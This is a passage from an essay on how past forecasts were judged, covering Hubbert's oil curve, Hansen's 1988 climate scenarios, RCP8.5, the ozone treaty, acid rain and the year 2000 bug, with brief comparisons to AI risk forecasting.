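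Many of these disturbances average out over long periods, and the long-run evidence favours Simon. Our World in Data shows that real prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Prices should have climbed if miners had been forced into steadily more expensive deposits without better methods to offset the cost. Kirchner does cite a modest upward trend since 1950 across the broader set of 42 commodities, but it is far smaller than the steep rise Ehrlich expected.

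Meadows also objected that prices leave out much of the social and environmental damage from mining. A metal can get cheaper while that damage grows. This is a fair criticism of using prices to measure sustainability, but it concerns pollution more than exhaustion.

### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert's oil forecasts start from the fact that output of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under the curve in between equals the total that people ever extract. Hubbert's method in its later mathematical form is

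dQ/dt = aQ(1 − Q/U),

where Q is the oil pumped so far, U is the total that people will ever pump, and a is the initial growth rate. Output grows almost exponentially at first, peaks when half of U is gone, and then falls as symmetrically as it rose.

In 1956 Hubbert forecast that US oil output would peak around 1965 if the country's total recoverable oil was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Output peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and then declined for most of the next four decades. Few long-range resource forecasts have been as accurate, and this success gave later warnings about world oil much of their credibility.

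Hubbert also estimated that the world would ultimately produce 1,250 billion barrels of oil, with output peaking around 2000. In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast that conventional oil production would peak before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert, later predicted that world output would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World output has since grown by more than a fifth and reached a record high in 2025.

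The weak point is U, an assumed input that depends on price and technology as well as geology, just as reserves do. American companies drilled sideways through shale and cracked the rock with high-pressure fluid, which made it profitable to produce oil that forecasters had left out of the total. US output of crude and similar light oils reached 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, about 40 percent above the 1970 peak. Hubbert's curve was a reasonable guide to the older kinds of oil field, but it could not be used to predict when companies would start producing from a new kind.

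Defenders of peak oil can point out that the United States supplied all of the recent growth in world output. In the Energy Institute's figures, world output of crude and similar light oils rose by 4.1 million barrels a day between 2015 and 2025, while output outside the United States was 72.2 million barrels a day in both years. A peak outside the United States might look like this. But sanctions, Venezuela's economic collapse and OPEC's limits on its members also held output down, so these figures alone can't show that geology is the cause.

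A future peak in oil output wouldn't settle the matter either, because output would also fall along something like Hubbert's curve if world demand fell, even with plenty of oil left in the ground. Pan reports that forecasters at a Chinese state oil company's think tank believe China's demand for oil may already have peaked. A peak caused by depletion should come with high prices and costly new wells, whereas a fall in demand would tend to leave prices low.

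### $200 oil and other bets

In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker who believed Saudi output was close to its limit, bet $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. The journalist John Tierney, a friend of Simon's, took the other side. Oil was then about $65. It reached $145 in 2008, fell to about $50 in the recession, and averaged about $80 in 2010, or $71 in 2005 dollars, according to *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* (Elfenbein, 2010).

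Simmons lost more clearly than Ehrlich, because the price never came near $200, even at the top of the boom. He had claimed that Saudi output was near its limit and that prices would therefore triple within five years. The outcome refuted only the second claim. Saudi Arabia produced 11.4 million barrels a day in 2025, slightly less than in 2015, which is equally compatible with a limit and with deliberate restraint.

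Deadlines can matter as much as the choice of quantity. Elfenbein also mentions Jim Sinclair, a gold trader who offered to bet $1 million that gold would reach $1,650 an ounce by the second week of January 2011. Gold was below $1,450 that week, but it passed $1,650 that August. Sinclair was wrong on the terms he set, although his forecast would have been useful to someone who only wanted to know which way gold was heading.

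Losing a bet rarely changes anyone's mind. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that that year or one of the next two would be the warmest on record by three separate measures. He won within six months. The loser, Hugh Ellsaesser, told Meadows that Hansen had been lucky, much as Ehrlich's supporters had said of Simon. One warm year is weak evidence about a trend, so a sceptic could accept the result without changing their view much.

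Ehrlich declined Simon's offer of a second, larger bet on resource prices. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed betting on a set of environmental indicators instead, but Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Kirchner reports that the environmental indicators have since had mixed results, while Simon's preferred measures improved markedly. Each man wanted to bet on the measures he expected to prove him right, and they could both have been right, since human welfare can improve while the environment deteriorates.

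Meadows listed physical measures that might have suited Ehrlich better, such as the grade of ore that miners dig or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal. Ehrlich would probably have won a long bet on the grade of copper ore, which has fallen a lot over the past century. But Simon never denied that miners use up the best ore first. He thought they would learn to work poor ore cheaply, so a bet on ore grade would not have tested their disagreement. A bet over thirty or forty years on the labour and capital needed per ton would have been better, because Ehrlich expected that to rise and Simon expected it to fall. Proxies for AI risk should likewise be measures on which the two sides' forecasts differ.

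## Climate projections and the error in assumed emissions

When Arrhenius calculated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, he used a good equation but guessed future emissions poorly. Climate scientists can now assess a model's equations separately from its assumed emissions by comparing the warming it projected per unit of added heating with the warming observed per unit.

### Warming per unit of heating

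Greenhouse gases trap heat that would otherwise escape to space. Scientists call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance radiative forcing, and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Emissions raise the concentration of these gases in the air, which increases the forcing and warms the surface. A modeller who assumes too many emissions will therefore project too much warming, even if the model's physics is perfect.

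Suppose a model assumed 2.0 W/m² of added forcing and projected 1.0 °C of warming, but the actual forcing was 1.4 W/m² and the actual warming was 0.7 °C. The projection was more than 40 percent too high, but warming per W/m² was 0.5 °C in both the model and the world. With the actual forcing, the model would have projected 0.7 °C, so the whole error came from the assumed forcing.

The same division can expose a lucky forecast, such as model 2 in this table.

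| | Added forcing | Warming | Warming per W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 1.4 W/m² | 0.7 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Model 1 | 2.0 W/m² | 1.0 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Model 2 | 1.0 W/m² | 0.7 °C | 0.7 °C |

Model 2 got the temperature exactly right because its assumed forcing was too low and its response to forcing was too strong, so the two errors cancelled. With accurate forcing, it would predict too much warming.

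Researchers usually multiply the last column by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives 1.85 °C per doubling for both Model 1 and the real world.

### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Fourteen came from individual papers and three from the first three IPCC reports. The researchers compared each projection only with observations from after it was published, because modellers can tune a model to match the past. To allow for uncertainty about what actually happened, they combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of the forcing. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

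On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four had projected too much warming, and three too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. Five that had missed on temperature now matched, and one that had matched by luck no longer did.

The table shows some of the results. A skill score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than assuming that the temperature would not change.

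| Projection | Temperature alone | Skill | Corrected for forcing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Consistent | 0.91 | Response too strong | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too little warming | 0.19 | Response too weak | 0.42 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too much warming | 0.67 | Consistent | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | Too much warming | 0.38 | Consistent | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | Too much warming | 0.48 | Consistent | 0.79 |
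| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | Too little warming | 0.66 | Response too strong | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | Consistent | 0.63 | Consistent | 0.86 |

Nordhaus also criticized World3, and Schneider later sided with Ehrlich against Simon. Schneider's 1971 model failed both tests because it responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide.

Mitchell's projection is a real example of model 2. Several models from the early 1970s made two errors that largely cancelled. They left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and they ignored the time the deep ocean takes to warm, which made their response too strong.

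The team's summary on the blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". The study supports this, though less strongly than the rise from 10 to 14 suggests, because the average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The corrected test is also easier to pass in some cases, because uncertainty about the real forcing widens the range of acceptable answers. Gavin Schmidt, a coauthor, works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, although the team published its data and code for anyone to check.

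These projections still passed a harder test than World3, which mostly had to predict continued growth. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended that trend would have missed the warming that followed.

### Hansen's three scenarios

The most disputed projections in the table came from James Hansen, the NASA scientist who won the $100 bet on record warmth. In June 1988, he told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate and showed it a graph of three possible futures (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*).

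In *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, McKitrick and Christy (2018) read the numbers off Hansen's published graph and worked out the carbon dioxide levels he had assumed, in parts per million (ppm).

| Scenario | What Hansen assumed | Carbon dioxide in 2017 | Warming per decade, 1982–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Greenhouse gases grow exponentially, with no large volcanic eruptions | 410 ppm | 0.34 °C |
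| B | Greenhouse gases grow more slowly, with occasional eruptions that cool the Earth | 403 ppm | 0.29 °C |
| C | Greenhouse gases stop increasing after 2000, with occasional eruptions | 368 ppm | 0.18 °C |
| Observed | | 407 ppm | 0.19 °C |

Hansen described the scenarios inconsistently. In his spoken statement he called A "business as usual" and B "intermediate", so a senator who only listened could reasonably have taken A as the forecast. The scientific paper he attached to the testimony described A as eventually "on the high side of reality" and B as "perhaps the most plausible". His maps of future temperatures used B. Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008) notes that this inconsistency gave both sides evidence to cite.

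### Michaels's testimony

Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified to a House committee in July 1998. According to Cato's published text (1998), he said that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45 °C of warming between 1988 and 1997, but that ground thermometers had recorded 0.11 °C and weather balloons and satellites had shown cooling. He called the forecast "an astounding failure".

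The 0.45 °C came from scenario A. Michaels did not show scenarios B and C. According to *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 2* (dana1981, 2012), Michaels later defended the omission by saying that Hansen had called scenario A "business as usual".

That is a reason to include scenario A, but not to omit the others. Scenario A's conditions had also not been met, so the comparison was not a valid test of its forecast. dana1981 (2012), a pseudonymous writer for a website that rebuts climate sceptics, calculated that forcing between 1988 and 1998 had grown slightly less than even scenario C assumed. Even *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, a post on Climate Audit, a blog often critical of mainstream climate science, rejects the omission of B and C.

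Michaels had most of what he needed to make the correction himself. In the same testimony, he suggested that greenhouse gases might not have increased at the projected rate, and he cited evidence that carbon dioxide and methane were both growing more slowly than expected. This was a reason to check how the model would have done with the actual increases, but he treated it as another reason to dismiss the models.

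Nine years was also too short for the test. Natural swings of a few tenths of a degree can hide a decade of warming, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had cooled the Earth in the early 1990s. The satellite record that Michaels cited as evidence of cooling later showed clear warming. McKitrick and Christy, both critics of climate models, put the average of two satellite series at 0.17 °C per decade from 1982 to 2017.

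The testimony still had some influence. The committee's chairman, Jim Talent, concluded that predictions of global warming relied on "highly selective and misleading use of data", according to a newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group. The novelist Michael Crichton then wrote in *State of Fear* that Hansen had been wrong by 300 percent, about the error given by Michaels's two figures. Hansen replied in 2005 that erasing two of the three curves came close to scientific fraud. He added that scenario B had so far been almost exactly right, but admitted that the close match was partly luck because his model was too sensitive.

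### How much of Hansen's error the inputs explain

Critics had a better case once there were more years of data. In a 2018 newspaper article republished by the Cato Institute, Michaels and the meteorologist Ryan Maue showed all three scenarios and correctly said that C was the closest to observed temperatures. By 2017, scenario B, which Hansen thought most plausible, had overstated warming by about 54 percent.

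Hausfather and colleagues found that forcing in scenario B grew 27 percent faster than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21 percent too much warming for each unit of forcing. The assumed inputs explain about half of the error. The rest is within the uncertainty, so Hausfather and colleagues count scenario B as consistent. Some excess warming is also expected from Hansen's model, which gave 4.2 °C of eventual warming for doubled carbon dioxide, while he later estimated about 3 °C.

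McKitrick and Christy argue against replacing the forcing Hansen projected with the real forcing. They point out that his carbon dioxide forecast was nearly perfect and that converting gas concentrations into forcing is part of the modelling, so the replacement may excuse a mistake in the model.

This is a good objection to any correction that hides an error in that conversion. But most of the excess forcing in scenario B came from methane and CFCs and related gases, which Hansen assumed would become more abundant than they did. McKitrick and Christy accept that he overestimated methane and CFCs. Those are errors in assumed inputs, and governments caused part of the CFC error by agreeing to cut production to protect the ozone layer.

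They also ask why scenario C fit so well even though it held carbon dioxide at its 2000 level. They suggest that greenhouse gases may have had little effect after the 1990s. A simpler explanation is that a model with too little forcing and too strong a response can still produce the right temperature, as Mitchell's did.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The label that caused trouble for scenario A was later applied to RCP8.5, a much more widely used scenario. RCP8.5 is the highest of four standard paths for greenhouse gases, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs), that climate scientists adopted in 2011. In it, forcing reaches 8.5 W/m² by 2100. Over the century, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows about fivefold. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that this would warm the world by about 4.3 °C by the last two decades of the century.

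RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, but its emissions were high even for such a scenario. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), RCP8.5's designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of emissions among published scenarios without climate policy.

Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The choice of standard scenarios probably contributed too. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, says that for 15 years much climate research and policy had only three official reference scenarios: RCP8.5 and two later ones that were also high. Researchers therefore had few other baselines for showing what climate policy could prevent.

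The label also looked reasonable at first. In the decade before 2011, global emissions had grown by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and emissions were roughly tracking RCP8.5. Then growth slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower path.

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the scenario's coal assumptions were "exceptionally unlikely" and might require more coal than the world could recover. The second point calls for caution, because recoverable amounts can grow, as they have for oil. Cheap solar and wind power are a stronger reason to doubt the scenario, because they reduce demand for coal however much is in the ground. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters urged scientists in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Roger Pielke Jr. and Ritchie went further, calling the misuse of such scenarios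 a major failure of scientific integrity.

Defenders of RCP8.5 say it was always meant to explore dangerous but improbable outcomes. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop the pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". Exploring such outcomes is a good reason to run it, just as engineers test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry. Warming can also release more carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so forcing could be high even if human emissions are lower than the scenario assumed.

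Some defenders also pointed out that total emissions to date still matched RCP8.5. This argument is weaker because the controversial part of the scenario was its huge expansion of coal later in the century, which emissions up to 2020 could not test. Similarly, World3's match with data during the growth phase was little evidence for its projected collapse.

None of these defences justifies the label. A study that reports damage under RCP8.5 and calls the result "business as usual" turns a conditional finding into a bad forecast. Hausfather called this complaint "a reasonable criticism" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

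### The 2026 scenarios

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the climate models that will inform the next IPCC assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions.

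A month later President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The IPCC had not admitted this, and it does not design the scenarios. McSweeney and colleagues reply that RCP8.5 was not a prediction. They are right about the scenario itself, but some studies had presented it as the expected future.

The new top scenario, called "high", assumes that governments roll back their current climate policies. The world emits about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2024 to 2100 in this scenario, half as much as in SSP5-8.5. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran both through the same simple climate model and got 3.3 °C of warming by 2100 for the new scenario and 4.7 °C for the old one. Because the model was the same, the 1.4 °C difference comes entirely from the assumed inputs, not from a revised estimate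 of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

It is harder to say how much of the change reflects real progress. King (2026), who co-wrote the scenario paper, credits climate action in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*. The old worst case is about 1.7 °C warmer in 2100 than the path under current policies. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out that the average scenario without climate policy gave only about 3.5 °C, compared with 2.8 °C for current policies in their calculation. They therefore credit policy and technology with about 0.7 °C. The other 1.0 °C is the difference between the old worst case and the average no-policy scenario. Their estimate depends on what would have happened without climate policy, which nobody can observe, but the average no-policy scenario is a fairer starting point than RCP8.5.

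The low end of the range moved as well. The most optimistic old scenario assumed that emissions would start falling quickly in 2020. They did not, so that forecast no longer holds either, and every new scenario passes 1.5 °C of warming at least temporarily.

The new set no longer includes any scenario without climate policy. Its "medium" scenario keeps policies as they were in 2025 and reaches 2.9 °C of warming, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely outcome, give no probabilities for any of the seven scenarios, and describe plausibility as "a subjective judgment". People will probably call the medium scenario "business as usual" anyway. This would be a smaller mistake than it was with RCP8.5, but still a mistake, because governments may strengthen or abandon their policies.

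A lower top emissions scenario doesn't rule out extreme warming. The climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate, and *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from the Dutch government research agency PBL, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C. Temperatures in the new high scenario also keep rising after 2100, and by about 2150 they reach the old one's 2100 level.

### Where the method stops working

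PBL also notes that temperatures in recent years have risen faster than expected. The test by Hausfather and colleagues ended in 2017, so it doesn't cover this period. If the cause is cleaner air, with fewer particles that reflect sunlight, modellers had the wrong inputs. If clouds are amplifying the warming more than expected, the models respond too weakly. Scientists measure greenhouse gases well but the effect of the reflective particles poorly, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

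Hansen and colleagues had warned about this in 1998, when they argued that uncertainty about forcing had become a bigger problem than uncertainty about the climate's sensitivity. Uncertain forcing rules out an unconditional prediction, but scientists can still say how much warming would follow from a given amount of forcing. The advocacy group FreedomWorks overstated the problem when it reported the paper under the title *NASA Scientist Declares Climate Prediction Impossible*.

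A projected total can also be close to right because errors in its parts cancel. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's 1996 report, which had projected almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over thirty years. The sea rose by about 9. But the report had underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else. The close match is less reassuring because ice sheets could add much more water in future.

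Dividing warming by forcing also assumes that the relationship between them is roughly linear. This works when forcing grows steadily. In Hansen's scenario C, forcing levels off after 2000, but the surface keeps warming because the oceans are still responding to earlier forcing, so the warming per unit of forcing looks too high. Scenarios A and B came from the same model and passed the test, so C's failure partly reflects a weakness in the test.

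Most of the other forecasts lack the separate inputs that the method needs. World3 calculates population, industry and pollution internally, so nobody can substitute real emissions and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Hubbert did use a separate input, total recoverable oil, but nobody can measure that until extraction ends. Ehrlich's famine forecast had no model to rerun. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can measure some inputs, such as computing power, but they have no tested equation for calculating the level of danger from them.

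## Warnings that led to action on ozone, acid rain and the year 2000 bug

Governments cut production of CFCs, the spray-can and refrigerator gases whose growth Hansen overestimated, because chemists warned that they destroy ozone. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of self-defeating forecast a "suicidal prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

Merton was mainly interested in the opposite case, the self-fulfilling forecast. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent makes its customers withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the ruin as proof that they were right all along. Self-defeating forecasts allow a similar mistake. When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the forecaster can cite the outcome as proof that the warning worked, and a critic can cite it as proof that there was never any danger.

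The outcome alone can't settle this. Suppose the forecaster thinks that action reduced the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 2 percent, while the critic thinks it was 2 percent all along. Both gave a 98 percent chance to what happened, so it favours neither of them. Three other questions can help:

- **Inputs:** Did the action change the quantity that the forecast depended on?
- **Model:** Does a model that others have checked against independent data show harm without the action?
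- **Comparison:** Did places that did not act fare worse?

Checking whether the inputs changed is often enough to reject a claim that a warning worked. An essay on Human Progress, a website opposed to environmental pessimism, says *The Limits to Growth* was not self-defeating because population and the world economy kept growing. This is a good argument against the claim that the book's warning prevented a collapse. The essay also credits human ingenuity for chimney scrubbers and substitutes for CFCs, but companies adopted both largely because governments required them to.

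### Ozone

Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning started from the fact that CFCs are too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

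Scientists were much less sure how much ozone the world would lose. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16 percent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. A year earlier, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded from the academy's estimates that the danger was shrinking.

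No model had predicted this hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly. The 1974 warning was right about the cause, but the forecasts built on it badly underestimated the damage over Antarctica. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, rose sharply where ozone fell.

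Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required rich countries to halve their CFC production, and later amendments turned this into a near-total ban. Under the treaty, countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it. CFCs last for decades in the air, so their concentration falls slowly. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, the amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

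Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. By 2065 in the simulation, two thirds of the ozone was gone, the Antarctic hole lasted all year, and people in a city like Washington could get sunburnt in five minutes.

The chemistry in this simulation is well tested, but the growth rate is an assumption. At 3 percent a year, annual production in 2065 would be ten times what it was in 1987. Production grew about twice that fast in the early 1970s, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before there was a treaty or anyone knew about the ozone hole. People would probably have reacted as the damage got worse. The simulation is therefore good evidence that unlimited CFC growth would have been disastrous, but weaker evidence that the world was heading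 there.

A later simulation does little to settle that doubt. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that ultraviolet damage to plants would have left more carbon dioxide in the air, adding 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming by late this century. But Newman and Oman were among the coauthors, and the simulation also used 3 percent growth, according to *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*, a summary from the British research centre UKCEH.

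NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the 2026 ozone hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, the seventh-largest in 48 years. Newman estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. This smaller claim doesn't require guessing how fast production would have grown, because it uses a chemical level that actually occurred.

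Researchers can't measure the Montreal Protocol's effect on the ozone layer by comparing countries that acted with countries that didn't. Every country has ratified the treaty, and even if some had not, winds spread CFCs around the world. The worst ozone loss was over Antarctica, which had no CFC factories.

The UN's 2022 assessment forecast that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether recovery is on schedule. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, caused the unusually large hole a year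 later.

Forecasts of the treaty's effect have been too optimistic. The University of Maryland paper *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the expected date for ozone-depleting chemicals to return to their pre-1980 level moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Better estimates of how long the chemicals last explain part of the delay, and leaks from old equipment explain some of the rest.

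Another cause is the treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Experts had assumed that 0.5 percent of these feedstocks would escape and that their use would decline. Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 percent in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. They also found that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, as quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If the leaks continue at this rate, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

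### Acid rain and the German forests

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls with the rain. In the late 1970s the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich argued that this acid was washing nutrients out of German forest soils and releasing aluminium that poisoned tree roots. In 1981 he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the first large forests would die within five years and were beyond saving.

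Official surveys seemed to confirm the warning, classing 8 percent of West Germany's forest as damaged in 1982, 34 percent in 1983 and 50 percent in 1984. But much of this rise came from changes in how foresters did the survey, and the totals included trees that had lost little more than a tenth of their needles.

The West German government responded quickly with a 1983 regulation that gave large power stations until 1988 to install scrubbers or close. The country's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two thirds during the 1980s. The forests did not die, so many Germans concluded that the warning had saved them.

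Emission cuts can't explain why the forests survived to the end of Ulrich's five-year forecast in 1986, because most of the cuts came later. Many of the scrubbers were not yet running by then, and decades of acid were still in the soil. Ulrich had also said that the first forests were beyond saving, so he did not expect cuts to rescue them.

The evidence that forests would have died widely without the cuts is also weak. A ten-year US government research programme reported in 1990 that acid rain was harming some lakes and high-altitude spruce but found no general decline of forests. In 1992 Pekka Kauppi and colleagues reported in *Science* that the volume of wood in Europe's forests had grown by about a quarter since 1971. Nitrogen from the same polluted air may have helped by fertilizing the trees. Drought also thins tree crowns. In 2020, after three dry years, German foresters found more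 trees with badly thinned crowns than in any survey from the 1980s, although sulphur emissions had fallen by more than 90 percent.

Defenders of the acid rain warning have a good case from soil chemistry. At Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, scientists replaced the calcium that acid rain had removed from the soil of one valley, and the sugar maples there became healthier than those nearby. Trees can keep growing fast for a while as the soil gets poorer, so fast growth doesn't rule out soil damage. The emissions cuts probably prevented real damage, though it would have been slower and patchier than the headlines suggested.

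Power stations in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, unlike those in West Germany, went on burning high-sulphur brown coal without scrubbers, and spruce forests died across tens of thousands of hectares in the mountains along the Czechoslovak-East German border. This shows that sulphur pollution can kill a forest. But the air there was far more polluted than in most of West Germany, and the trees had started dying in the 1960s, well before the two sides' policies diverged. West Germany's forests might have survived their lower pollution levels without scrubbers.

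### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program that calculates age by subtracting a birth year of 65 from 99 gets 34, but a year later it subtracts 65 from 00 and gets −65. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, and in the 1990s some began to warn that banks, power grids and government offices could all fail at once.

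Estimates of worldwide spending on year 2000 repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, including roughly $100 billion in the United States. Programmers rewrote or replaced much of the faulty code on which the forecast depended.

Organisations could also check the danger directly by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Such tests are better evidence than most models, but they show only that individual systems would have failed. Nobody had a tested model of how thousands of small failures would combine, or of how fast staff would fix them.

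Some faults went unfixed. A few days before the new year, card machines stopped working in thousands of British shops because the machines checked dates several days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, so the women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the mistake for months. These failures were serious for the people affected, but they did not spread to other systems.

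Italy and Russia started their year 2000 repairs late and spent far less than the United States, yet neither had major breakdowns. The United States had been worried enough to let some embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours. Many small firms did almost nothing and also had little trouble. These cases weaken the claim that the repairs prevented a catastrophe. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

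Countries that prepared little were partly protected because they used software that American companies had already corrected, and many of them relied less on old mainframe computers. A large bank that copied Italy's relaxed approach could have fared much worse. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against predictions of general collapse, but much weaker evidence that repairing important systems was unnecessary.

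In a prominent 1998 forecast, Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance that the bug would cause a severe global recession at 70 percent. The recession did not come. The repairs don't excuse his forecast, because he knew that companies were spending heavily on them and should already have allowed for them in his figure. Someone who had put the chance of such a recession at 5 percent would have given a 95 percent chance of avoiding one, compared with Yardeni's 30 percent, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of about three.

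### Claiming the credit in advance

The answers depend on exactly which warning is under test:

| Warning | Did action change the input? | Does checked evidence show harm without action? | Did places that did not act fare worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs will seriously deplete ozone | Yes | Yes, though the size of the harm depends on assumed growth | No comparison possible |
| German forests will die within five years | Yes, but mostly too late to matter | No | Partly, but at much higher pollution levels |
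| Unrepaired computers will make date errors | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, though few errors were serious |
| The bug will cause general breakdown | Yes | No | No |

The evidence that a warning prevented a catastrophe is strongest for ozone, even without a comparison between countries. Action on acid rain and the year 2000 bug probably prevented some harm, but there is little evidence that it prevented the disasters predicted in headlines.

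Forecasters could make these disputes easier to settle by publishing two forecasts, one with action and one without. Ulrich could have said how many spruce stands he expected to die by 1990 if emissions stayed the same, and how many if West Germany cut them by two thirds. The government's cuts would have made the first forecast impossible to test, but not the second. If the second had also predicted mass death, the healthy forests would have counted against him.

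A claim that action prevented a disaster is much weaker if it is made only afterwards, because governments and companies nearly always do something between a warning and its deadline. A forecaster who can choose which action to credit once the result is known will rarely have to admit a mistake, and AI forecasters will face the same temptation if a law or a slowdown voids their forecasts. The UN's ozone assessments avoid this by publishing recovery dates that assume current policies continue. Outsiders could therefore see that the expected return of ozone-depleting chemicals to pre-1980 levels had slipped by 17 years, and start looking for the leaks.

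## How a scenario comes to be remembered as a failed prediction

Publishing a forecast in advance helps only if people later remember it accurately. *The Limits to Growth* stated its main condition in its introduction, but within about twenty years journalists and a think tank were describing it as a failed prediction that oil would run out by the 1990s, or that society would perish by the 1980s. Something similar happened to *AI 2027* within nine months.

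### Near dates in a book about the next century

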